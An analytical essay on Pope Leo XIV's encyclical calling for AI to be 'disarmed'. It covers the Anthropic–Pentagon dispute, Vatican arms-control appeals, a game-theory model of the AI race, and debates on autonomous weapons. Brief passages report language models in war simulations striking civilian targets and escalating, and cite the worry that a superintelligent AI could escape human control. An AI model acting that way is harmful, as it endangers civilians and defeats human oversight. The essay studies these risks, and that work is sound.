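Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule soon led to a conflict between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, the American AI company Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to drop all its usage restrictions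 so that Claude could run on GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave practical reasons in emails to the department. He did not think Claude was reliable enough yet to conduct autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect people enough. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted one.

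The Pentagon replied that a contractor should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's worries understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. A department spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that month that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If so, the two restrictions would have had little practical effect on the military. But "human involvement" is a loose standard, which a person can meet just by switching on an autonomous weapon.

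Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" of its products. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei replied publicly that he could not "in good conscience" agree. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

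A supply chain risk label lets the government exclude a company because its products might expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage. Hegseth applied it under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A group of Catholic theologians and ethicists filed a brief supporting the company. They did not speak for the Holy See, whose objection to autonomous weapons goes further than Anthropic's. Tomasi had rejected them even if they worked perfectly, while Amodei's doubts were about reliability and could fade as models improve.

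In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures against Anthropic in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but found that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also found that Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, which made sabotage hard to imagine.

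In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second label, citing the danger of judges managing military technology "during an active military conflict". On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports the majority's view that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's opinions.

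Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her argument about the meaning of "risk" is strong, because a saboteur hides his actions and Anthropic had put its limits in the contract. The Pentagon's supporters care more about the effect on operations. Writing for a pro-Trump policy institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor with control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people who depend on its product. A commander may not care that the limits were disclosed if they stop the software from carrying out an order during a battle.

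The two rulings concern separate labels, so both remain in effect. The label upheld in Washington still bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Neither court has decided whether autonomous weapons are acceptable.

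The case also complicates Leo's claim that private interests were pushing states towards military AI. Here a government was pushing a company to allow more uses of its AI, and the company risked a large contract by refusing. Hegseth's remark about the other vendors suggests that Leo's claim may be more accurate for the rest of the industry.

### The Holy See's appeals, February to May 2026

On the day Hegseth issued his memo, Leo told ambassadors to the Holy See that "a diplomacy based on force" was replacing one that sought agreement. Monsignor Daniel Pacho repeated those words in February at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a UN negotiating body separate from the CCW. He said that when autonomous weapons become the combatants, human moral judgement and "the burden of responsibility" disappear, which makes it easier to start a war. He asked states to "immediately" establish a moratorium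 on developing and using these weapons.

Crux (2026) fairly contrasted Pacho's speech with the Pentagon's memo, since Hegseth thought delay was the greater danger while Pacho wanted everyone to accept a moratorium. Gallagher and Balestrero had both already asked for one under Francis. The Conference was also an unpromising place to make the request. Pacho himself complained that a years-long stalemate had kept it from its purpose of negotiating disarmament treaties.

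Leo's relations with the White House were tense by Easter, partly over the Iran war. In his address on 5 April, he repeated Francis's lament about the "great thirst for death" in the world's conflicts (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Later that month, his diplomats raised their concerns about AI in New York, where members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were reviewing how well it was working.

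On 29 April the Holy See (2026) argued that AI in nuclear decision-making would leave leaders less time to think and make miscalculation more likely. If warning software rated a report of incoming missiles as almost certainly genuine, a president with a few minutes to respond might have no way of finding out why. The diplomats were also worried about this opacity, and insisted that nuclear decisions be "firmly rooted in human responsibility". The Vatican later referred to human responsibility again when it announced the 2027 theme.

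Their point about time is open to challenge. Software that analysed sensor data faster could give a president more minutes to decide, if the armed forces did not use the time saved to respond faster themselves. The memo's strong emphasis on speed gives some reason to doubt this restraint, although it does not discuss nuclear command. The objection about opacity holds either way, because extra minutes help little if nobody can examine the basis for the warning.

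Two days later, the Holy See (2026) told a disarmament committee that letting automated systems make decisions about nuclear weapons raised "profound ethical and security concerns". It supported efforts to "prohibit and regulate" such technologies, without specifying which uses states should ban and which they should regulate. It also urged countries to join the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Leo signed *Magnifica humanitas* two weeks later.

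## What the encyclical means by "disarming" AI

Leo signed *Magnifica humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, and published it on 25 May. The call to disarm AI comes in paragraph 110 of 245. The earlier paragraphs discuss Church history, moral principles and the control of technology, which helps explain why the phrase covers much more than weapons.

Leo XIV (2026) opens *Magnifica Humanitas* with a choice between two building projects from the Bible. The builders of the Tower of Babel tried to reach heaven and failed. Nehemiah persuaded the discouraged people of Jerusalem to rebuild their walls, each doing a part. Leo uses Babel to represent technology that serves domination, and the rebuilding of Jerusalem to represent technology that people shape together.

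The first of the five chapters traces Catholic social teaching from 1891 to the present, and the second sets out its principles. The third, on technology and dominance, contains the main discussion of AI and a criticism of movements that hope to enhance or surpass human beings. The fourth covers truth, work and freedom. The fifth is about war and diplomacy and includes the case against letting machines decide to kill.

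The encyclical's second chapter draws on the Church's teaching that the goods of the earth are meant for everyone, so owners must use their property for the common good. Leo extends this to patents, algorithms, digital platforms and data, according to a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary in *RTMH* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and disagrees with much of the encyclical. On this view, a company that owns a powerful AI model has duties to people other than its customers and shareholders.

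### The launch at the Vatican

Leo presented the encyclical in person, which The Pillar's *Pope Leo: AI needs to be ‘disarmed’* called unprecedented. Colsy (2026) reported in *Pope Leo XIV unveils first encyclical with call to ‘disarm’ AI* that three cardinals joined him. One was Michael Czerny, whose department announced the 2027 peace theme less than three months later. The other speakers included the British theologian Anna Rowlands and Christopher Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who leads research into what happens inside AI models.

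In his speech *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) said he had listened to engineers working on technologies that could relieve "immense suffering", and to officials and parents. He had also heard about weapons that hardly anyone could govern effectively, and about algorithms that used prejudiced data to deny people healthcare or jobs. He had come to believe that AI "needs to be disarmed", and he admitted choosing a strong word to get attention.

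Leo compared this to nuclear disarmament, which the Church has long supported. But he also said that AI, "like nuclear energy", must serve everyone. He seems to want something like a world that keeps nuclear power stations but gives up nuclear weapons. The comparison explains his aim better than how to achieve it. A warhead is a separate object that inspectors can count and engineers can dismantle, whereas the same AI model might both summarise medical research and help plan an air raid.

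In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) said that every leading AI lab, including his own, works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He listed geopolitics, pride, ambition, and the need to stay commercially viable and at the front of research. He asked for informed critics outside those pressures to tell the labs when they were failing.

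Olah also asked the Church to help with three problems. AI may displace workers on a very large scale, and nobody has a mechanism for sharing its gains with poorer countries. People need an idea of how families could flourish if AI is everywhere. And researchers do not know what AI models are. He politely departed from the encyclical on this last point. Leo says in it that AI systems feel neither joy nor pain, but Olah said his team keeps finding internal states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief, and that he did not know what this meant.

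His presence annoyed some people. The musician and professor David Lowery accused Anthropic of trading on the Church's moral authority before selling shares to the public, according to POLITICO Magazine's *Does JD Vance Have to Choose Between Pope Leo and Peter Thiel?* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that tells the public not to rely on AI companies' good intentions may win customers by appearing unusually honest, even though the advice is sound.

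The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, thinks that AI very likely generated large parts of the encyclical. He calls the evidence overwhelming and cites short reports by two other writers, one of whom names Anthropic's Claude as the most likely assistant. If they are right, it is embarrassing, because Leo warns in the encyclical that relying on ready-made answers can weaken people's creativity and judgement. It would not affect the document's standing in the Church, which depends on the pope having issued it, whoever drafted it.

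### The steps towards disarming AI

The argument starts in paragraph 92, where Leo objects to letting efficiency, control and profit alone decide what people build. He calls this the technocratic paradigm, a term Francis used before him. He adds that new technical power can do good or harm, and that technical progress without moral progress will backfire.

He then says that private companies control much of the most advanced technology, that they have more power than many governments, and that the public cannot easily see or check what they do. The comparison with governments is plainly true for small countries but less obviously true for the United States, whose president had three months earlier ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

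Leo begins his discussion of AI in paragraph 97 by acknowledging that any statement about it may soon be out of date and that even the people who make these systems understand them only partly. He says developers do not design every detail but set up a framework in which the system "grows", so it is more "cultivated" than "built".

Leo is much more confident in paragraph 99, where he says that AI systems imitate some functions of human intelligence, often faster than people can, but do not understand what they produce and have no moral conscience. Häggström sees a tension between the two paragraphs, though perhaps not a full contradiction, because it is hard to be sure what a system lacks while conceding that nobody knows how it works inside. Leo could answer that his confidence comes from a belief about the human soul. Häggström does not share that belief but accepts that it makes the position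 coherent.

Most of the argument for disarming AI does not depend on this dispute. Leo's next concern is software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. He fears that people will use it to avoid responsibility, and that decisions will no longer allow for compassion or the hope that a person can change. Mowshowitz replies that this is a complaint about rules in general, and that rules often protect people without connections. He cites American universities that stopped using the SAT, a standardised admissions test, in the name of equality. He thinks poor applicants did better with the test than with officials who judged the whole person.

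Leo would probably answer that somebody also chose the rules. Like Francis in his 2024 peace message, he denies that technology is neutral, and he counts the people who regulate and use it among those who shape it. If a bank trains a program on its past loans, for example, somebody has to decide which loans count as successes and whether wrongly refusing a good customer is worse than lending to a bad one. The program then applies those choices to thousands of people who never hear about them. Leo therefore wants someone to be answerable at every stage and the people affected to be able to challenge a decision.

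In paragraph 106, Leo writes that slowing the spread of AI does not have to mean opposing progress and can be "an exercise of responsible care for the human family". He asks for strong laws, independent oversight, informed users and a political system that takes responsibility. He is talking about how quickly society adopts AI, not how quickly laboratories develop more capable models. A government could delay automated welfare decisions for five years without slowing the laboratories. When a public argument about pausing AI broke out in September 2026, Wysocki (2026) wrote in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’* that the pope had been talking about a pause long before. That fairly describes his general attitude, but paragraph 106 does not call for a halt to research.

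Paragraph 107 discusses aligning AI with human values. Leo objects that the word "human" obscures the choice of whose values to use. For him, a better-behaved AI is not enough if only a few people decide what counts as good behaviour, because the values of whoever controls the system will become an "invisible infrastructure" for everyone else. He wants open discussion of the ethical frameworks that companies use, and politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating".

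The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon illustrates the problem because a handful of executives and officials were settling the limits on Claude in a contract negotiation. Neither Anthropic's better-sounding values nor the government's legal authority would meet Leo's condition that communities be able to take part and ask questions.

Just before paragraph 110, Leo argues that AI tends to strengthen people who are already powerful, and that society must expose the monopolies behind it and make them serve the common good. Mowshowitz doubts the first claim, at least in the long run, and says Leo offers no evidence for it.

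### Paragraph 110

"Disarming" AI means, first of all, freeing it from a mentality of "armed" competition. Leo says this competition is now economic and cognitive as well as military. Cognitive competition probably means a contest to shape what people know and how they think. In his speech at the launch, he said that peace is at risk when technology "weakens our critical sense".

He then says the competitors join a "race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets" to gain geopolitical or commercial dominance. The motive matters because Leo does not object to better algorithms as such. A hospital that improves its software for finding tumours is not racing in his sense, but a company is if it releases a model before finishing its safety tests because a rival is about to release one.

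Disarming also means rejecting the idea that technical power gives its owners the right to decide for everyone else. Even if one company won the race and had no competitors left, AI would remain armed in Leo's sense for as long as that company could impose its decisions on everyone else.

For Leo, disarming AI means keeping technology from dominating humanity, not rejecting it. At the launch, he said, "Let's not fear artificial intelligence", and added that disarming was not enough because people must also build. In paragraph 111 of the encyclical, he holds developers responsible for their design choices.

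An army could give up every autonomous weapon without doing most of what Leo calls for in paragraph 110. It is harder to imagine a country giving up the pursuit of dominance through AI but keeping such weapons, because it would have much less reason to want them.

### The race as a game

Leo treats the AI race as something its participants could leave. Many of them say they can't, because stopping alone would only let someone else win. The calculation below uses hypothetical numbers to show why both can have a point.

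Two rival countries or companies each choose whether to race or hold back, for instance by testing their systems for longer. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they spend heavily and take risks but neither gets ahead. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The table shows the payoffs for one rival.

| One side's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
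|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, with no penalty | 4 | 1 |
| Race, with a penalty of 4 detected with probability *p* | 4 − 4*p* | 1 − 4*p* |

Without a penalty, each side does better by racing, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both sides therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even when neither side is wicked or stupid, and a promise to hold back does not help, because each side would gain by breaking it.

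Suppose an agreement imposes a penalty of 4 on anyone caught racing, and inspectors catch a racer with probability *p*, so a racer loses 4*p* on average. Against a restrained rival, holding back is better when 3 is greater than 4 − 4*p*, or when *p* is above 1/4. Against a racing rival, it is better when 0 is greater than 1 − 4*p*, which gives the same threshold. Both sides therefore still race if inspectors catch one racer in ten, but hold back if they catch half.

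Inspections can therefore work even if they are far from perfect, as long as the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is larger than the gain from cheating. John XXIII asked for mutual checks of this kind in 1963.

The result depends heavily on the size of the prize. Suppose each side believes that the first to build a vastly more capable AI will dominate the world, so a side that races alone expects 8 instead of 4. Racing while the rival holds back then yields 5 more than restraint, so a penalty of 4 would not deter it even if detection were certain. An agreement would need harsher penalties, or the rivals would have to stop believing that being first brings dominance.

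If inspectors also wrongly punish a restrained side with probability *q*, holding back is better only when *p* − *q* is above 1/4. Accusing everyone half the time would therefore have no deterrent effect, because *p* and *q* would be equal.

Leo's talk of a "mentality" has a place in the calculation alongside inspections and penalties. Suppose both sides care less about dominance, so that racing alone is worth only 2 to them. Each would then prefer to hold back, even without a penalty, if it expected the other to do so, since restraint by both is worth 3. Each would still race if it expected the other to race. Changing what the rivals want turns a problem of enforcement into one of trust, which is roughly what John XXIII meant by disarmament reaching people's souls. Each side still has to know that the other has changed too.

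The game has no one to enforce the penalty, and no authority above the United States and China could enforce it on either of them. Its two players meet only once, while real rivals meet repeatedly and can answer restraint with restraint. It gives no payoff to people outside the race, although Leo cares most about them. The payoffs are also based on the assumption that racing is bad for the racers, and much of the disagreement about the encyclical is over that assumption. Someone who thinks that fast competition brings cures and wealth sooner would give both sides more than 3 for racing, and would see no dilemma.

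### Who welcomed the call

Some of the praise came from the technology industry. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told POLITICO Magazine that religions start with humanity, while technology people start with what they are making and then think about its effect on people. Three months later, Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates wrote that the encyclical "lays a strong foundation for the work that needs to be done", according to McLellan (2026) in the National Catholic Reporter. But Blake Scholl, who runs a company developing a supersonic airliner, called the encyclical a "bad take", according to the newsletter Tech Brew.

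The encyclical was published during a fight in Washington over AI regulation. The week before, President Trump had nearly signed an order giving the government more power over AI systems, but changed his mind after objections from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and others. Sacks then said the pope was right to want AI to serve human dignity, but asked how people could stop a government with "sweeping power over AI development" from using it to censor and spy on them.

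Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic who has supported Trump's hands-off approach, called what he had read "very profound", though OSV News (2026) reported that he had read only "bits and pieces". Interior Secretary Doug Burgum was less complimentary about Leo's comments on AI, and The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Reignites Feud With the Pope* quotes him as saying he hadn't known that "tech editorializing" was part of a pope's job.

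The Mexican president, Claudia Sheinbaum, read two paragraphs aloud at a press conference, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said he would take the encyclical on his summer holiday. McLellan treats these responses as signs that it is gaining traction. They show that politicians were reading it, or at least wanted to appear to be, but none committed a government to slowing AI development. Elham Tabassi, who directs AI work at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, had predicted that the encyclical would influence conversations without driving legislation.

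The most practical response came from Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley. After meeting Leo in August, he wrote to the heads of eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, to ask how they would follow the encyclical. His letter to Meta (Khanna, 2026) asked which of its policies fitted the principles of human dignity and equality, how those principles affected its products and employment, and whether it agreed with the pope's emphasis on them. A company can answer all three agreeably without mentioning the race. Khanna might have learned more by asking what each company would give up if its competitors agreed to do the same.

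Researchers who worry about AI safety had mixed reactions. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, welcomed the pope's intervention. Häggström admired paragraph 107 and hoped that the Church would join a wider alliance against reckless AI companies. But he thought it bizarre that Leo did not discuss the possibility that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, might escape human control and destroy humanity.

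*What the Pope got wrong* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, makes the same complaint. It praises Leo's criticism of the race and of private power, but says much of the encyclical reads like an AI ethics paper from 2022, preoccupied with biased algorithms and water use. It also points out that the Vatican had taken catastrophic risks more seriously in *Antiqua et nova*, sixteen months earlier. Some Catholics thought these critics had expected the wrong kind of document. Carlo Martinucci, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said the encyclical was about Catholic social teaching in a time shaped by AI, not about AI itself.

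The omission affects what disarming can achieve. Leo sees the danger in people who use AI to dominate others, so he wants to change their motives and limit their power. But if an AI system could pursue aims that nobody chose, a well-meaning owner would not be enough to prevent harm. Slowing the race would still help by giving researchers more time to find such problems. The pope and the safety researchers can therefore want some of the same policies while disagreeing about what an AI system is.

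### Objections

Peter Thiel, a technology investor who co-founded the software company Palantir, said that Leo's calls for regulation made him a "Chinese communist agent". The insult is silly, but a related argument is serious. If American companies listen to the pope and Chinese companies do not, his appeal will mainly give China the lead. Pete Hegseth's AI strategy for the Pentagon is based on a similar fear of falling behind.

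That argument is correct about holding back alone, which earns 0 in the game above. But Leo asks for international agreement to curb the technological arms race, and an agreement binds both sides. The objection would defeat his proposal only if no agreement could be checked well enough to make cheating unattractive. That may turn out to be true, because an improved algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre, and Leo does not say how inspectors would deal with this. His case is stronger for measures that would barely slow a country down in any race, such as making a named person responsible for an automated decision or requiring a welfare office to explain a refusal.

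Sacks's worry about government power is harder to dismiss. Taking power away from companies usually means giving some of it to states, and states have armies and police. Subsidiarity, another of the principles in Leo's second chapter, would limit what states take on, because it holds that larger bodies should not take over what families, local communities and voluntary groups can do for themselves. His objection to morality "determined by a few" applies to a ministry as much as to a company. Still, strong laws need a strong enforcer, and he says less about restraining the enforcer than about restraining the companies. The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its limits on surveillance suggests he should have said more about it.

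Journalists drew different ideas of what "disarm" would require from the same paragraphs. RNS's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026) describes stricter regulation of AI companies and wide public participation. The Next Web's *Pope Leo XIV tells the Vatican to disarm AI* describes breaking up monopolies. DiResta, Hale and Patja (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV Takes on Silicon Valley*, present the encyclical as opposing centralised power, not technology.

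These readings could lead to conflicting laws. Breaking up a dominant AI company might leave several smaller ones racing harder, while letting rivals cooperate on safety might slow the race but strengthen their hold on the market. Leo dislikes both racing and monopoly, but he does not explain which is more important to reduce.

Leo's defenders can fairly reply that an encyclical sets out principles, which politicians are supposed to turn into rules. Leo himself said at the launch that the Church does not "possess technical answers". Some of his principles are also quite specific. A parliament could require every automated refusal of a benefit to have a responsible official, a stated reason and an appeal to a human being. Mowshowitz objects that nobody can make an AI's decisions fully transparent, any more than a human mind's, so a strict rule against opacity would amount to a ban. But judges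 have to give reasons for their rulings even though their minds are not fully transparent, and a law could require the same of an office that uses AI. The vagueness is a much bigger problem for the race, where even sympathetic governments would not know from paragraph 110 what they had to stop doing.

The most serious objection to Leo's position is that delaying useful technology can lead to deaths it would have prevented. Leo himself said that engineers are working on technologies that could relieve immense suffering. Mowshowitz says that slowing the spread of AI "helps no one", and Häggström, who wants more caution than most, thinks the encyclical does not properly weigh the harms of automation against the prosperity it has brought. If a diagnostic program would save 1,000 lives a year, delaying it six months for review would result in about 500 preventable deaths, and the review would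 be worth it only if it prevented something worse.

Leo's best reply is that he does not ask for everything to slow down equally. A government could approve the diagnostic program quickly and take much longer over software that decides who may see a doctor. It could also be strict about a system whose failures would be hard to reverse and lenient about one that a hospital can quickly switch off. Those distinctions fit his reasoning and would answer much of the objection, but he mostly leaves others to draw them. A cautious official who read only paragraph 106 could use it to justify delaying the diagnostic program too.

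## The encyclical's case against letting machines decide to kill

Leo leaves governments to work out which uses of AI to slow down, but in paragraphs 197 to 200 of *Magnifica humanitas* he draws one line himself: nobody may leave it to a machine to decide to kill. The core of his reasoning is in paragraph 198, which the USCCB, the conference of US bishops, quotes in its background paper on the encyclical and warfare. In steps, it goes as follows:

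1. Moral judgement is more than calculation, because it involves "conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person".
2. Artificial systems lack these things. (Leo had already said in paragraph 99 that they have no moral conscience.)
3. People may therefore not entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to them.

A soldier with a conscience can see that an order is wrong and refuse it, and one who is personally responsible has to answer for the killing afterwards. A sniper who recognises the enemy as a person may hold fire when he sees him carrying a wounded friend. Software that matches shapes to a target profile would fire anyway, unless a programmer had thought of that case.

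The conclusion does not quite follow from the first two steps. People let automatic signals decide which train goes first, though a signal has no conscience and an error can kill hundreds. Leo also needs the premise that a decision to kill must itself be a moral judgement, even if a machine would reach the same answer as a good judge. Many people will find that plausible, because a signal's designers are trying to prevent deaths, whereas whoever launches a weapon at someone wants that person dead, but Leo's best opponents reject the premise.

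The rule does not ban all military AI. Under paragraph 198, an army may use AI to translate intercepted messages, find mines or route ambulances. It may also use software that proposes targets, if a person really makes the decision. The phrase "otherwise irreversible" probably extends the rule to acts such as destroying a city's water supply. Leo can hardly have meant it to cover a ship's automatic defences, although a strict reading would include them because destroying an incoming missile is irreversible.

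He also argues that AI makes war quicker, more impersonal and easier to start. The last point, which the USCCB discusses separately under the heading "Reducing War's Threshold", is a prediction about AI's effects, while his first argument concerns who may make a certain kind of decision. That first argument does not rule out a drone whose pilot chooses every target, but having such drones may still tempt a government into a war it would otherwise have avoided. It does rule out an autonomous weapon, even in a war that would have happened anyway.

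### Robots compared with real soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, compares robots with soldiers as they actually behave. He cites a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's Office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% of them admitted mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property. About 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Anger and the loss of a comrade made abuses more likely.

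Leo says that moral judgement involves, among other things, recognising the other as a person. On these figures, many people stop doing so after months of combat.

Arkin gives six reasons why machines might do better. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure. It may have better sensors than a person. It feels no fear or anger. It need not distort new information to fit its expectations. It can combine reports from many sources faster than a human can. And a robot working alongside soldiers could report their crimes, which might discourage them.

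His example of distorted information is the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) adds that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected that identification. In this case, leaving the decision to people with consciences did not prevent the error.

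Arkin does not claim to have built a robot that obeys the laws of war, and he thinks it is too early to say whether anyone will. The unsolved problems he lists include how to turn the law into rules a machine can use, how to tell fighters from civilians, and how to assign responsibility. In a later published debate, he called the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable" but recommended autonomous weapons only for limited purposes, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the edge of a demilitarised zone.

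Experiments with language models so far give little support to Arkin's hope that machines would be steadier than soldiers because they do not get angry, although he was thinking of purpose-built robots. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 chose military actions. All three models chose some civilian targets, with LLaMA averaging 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more harm to civilians as a crisis went on. Drinkall's average score for expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a machine can evidently become harsher during a conflict without anger.

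Those three models are old, and their successors may behave differently. *WARBENCH* (2026), a later benchmark of military decisions, tests leading commercial models in extreme scenarios to see whether they overlook international law. Scores for models alone also cannot test Arkin's claim, which requires a comparison with soldiers facing the same situations.

But if he turns out to be right, and robots in some future war would kill 50 civilians where soldiers would kill 100, Leo's first argument would still forbid the robots. That would be hard to defend to the families of the 50 additional civilians killed by soldiers.

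He has a better answer than it may seem, because most of the advantages on Arkin's list do not require the robot to make the decision to kill. A remotely operated robot has no life to protect either, so its operator can afford to wait. Better sensors help whoever is looking. An army could also give a machine the power to block an attack without the power to launch one, and on the Vincennes such a system might have saved the airliner. Paragraph 198 seems to allow this, since a commander who holds fire can usually attack later, while nobody can undo a killing. (The exception is when the target is about to kill someone.)

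Arkin's remaining argument is mostly about speed, and also about missions where jamming cuts the link to the operator. In both cases an army cannot have both the robot's advantages and a human decision about each target, so it must choose between Arkin's position and Leo's.

### Wars that are easier to start

Even robots that always obeyed the laws of war could increase civilian deaths if they made wars more frequent. Suppose that AI cuts the number of civilians killed in each war by 30% but leads governments to fight 50% more wars of the same size. Total civilian deaths would rise by 5% (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). An increase of about 43% in the number of wars would be enough to cancel the gain from better conduct. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

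Leo's claim about speed is the best supported. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps using the Maven system needed only 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 support staff. A commander with a system like that can approve many more attacks in a day.

Arkin himself cites some evidence that technology makes killing more impersonal. Research on "numbed killing" found that people who kill from a great distance can pretend their victims are not human beings, and so feel no regret. Arkin uses this research to argue for building ethical limits into weapons, but Leo could also use it to argue for keeping people closer to what they do.

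The claim that AI makes wars easier to start is harder to support. A government that risks no soldiers of its own will probably face less opposition at home, but the same is true of one that uses cruise missiles or high-altitude bombers. Anyone who makes this argument has to explain why AI lowers the threshold for war more than those weapons did, or accept that the argument counts against those weapons too, which a pope may be happy to do.

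### Who answers for the killing

Philosophers had been arguing about responsibility for killings by robots for almost two decades when Leo published the encyclical. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or mistaken what the soldiers were doing. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should face one when the aircraft does it.

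The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the army about the risk, or if the machine has learned from experience and acts in ways they could not foresee, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer ordered the mission but did not choose the target. Sparrow does not think anyone can punish the machine either, because it cannot suffer. If engineers built one that could suffer as people do, he adds, sending it to be destroyed in battle would be as serious as sending a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of having robots.

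Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Sparrow compares it to the use of child soldiers, who can choose whom to shoot but are too young to be fully responsible for it. He thinks the gap matters because the least we owe an enemy is that someone accepts responsibility for killing him. Otherwise, we treat him "like vermin". The dead man's relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. This is close to what Leo means by recognising the other as a person, although Sparrow does not rely on any belief about God or the soul.

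The usual reply is that the commander is responsible, as with any other weapon. Artillery shells sometimes land in the wrong place, and the officer who orders the barrage accepts that risk. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for existing weapons, but he thinks it will fail once weapons really choose their own targets, because a court would then be punishing officers for something they could not control.

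International law already partly closes the gap. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists the relevant duties in the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. States must review a new weapon's legality before using it, attackers must take precautions, and commanders have their own duties, including under rules on failure to act. An officer who launches a weapon without good reason to trust it could therefore be at fault for the launch, whatever the weapon does next. That leaves atrocities caused by weapons that everyone had good reason to trust, which may be rare but would be the hardest to explain to the victims' relatives.

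For such cases, a senior figure could agree in advance to take the blame for whatever the weapon does. The relatives would then know who was responsible. But Sparrow thinks they also deserve reasons for this particular death, and that person would have none to give.

Robillard (2017), in *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong*, denies that there is a responsibility gap. He thinks there are "no killer robots, just us", so responsibility always stays with the people who make and use the machines. This is awkward for Leo, who largely agrees with him about what machines are. If AI systems do not understand what they produce, as Leo says, they cannot take over a decision any more than a landmine can.

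Leo's rule makes more sense if the wrong is that people start an attack that kills someone without any of them deciding that this person should die. On this reading, it hardly matters whether a machine can "really" decide.

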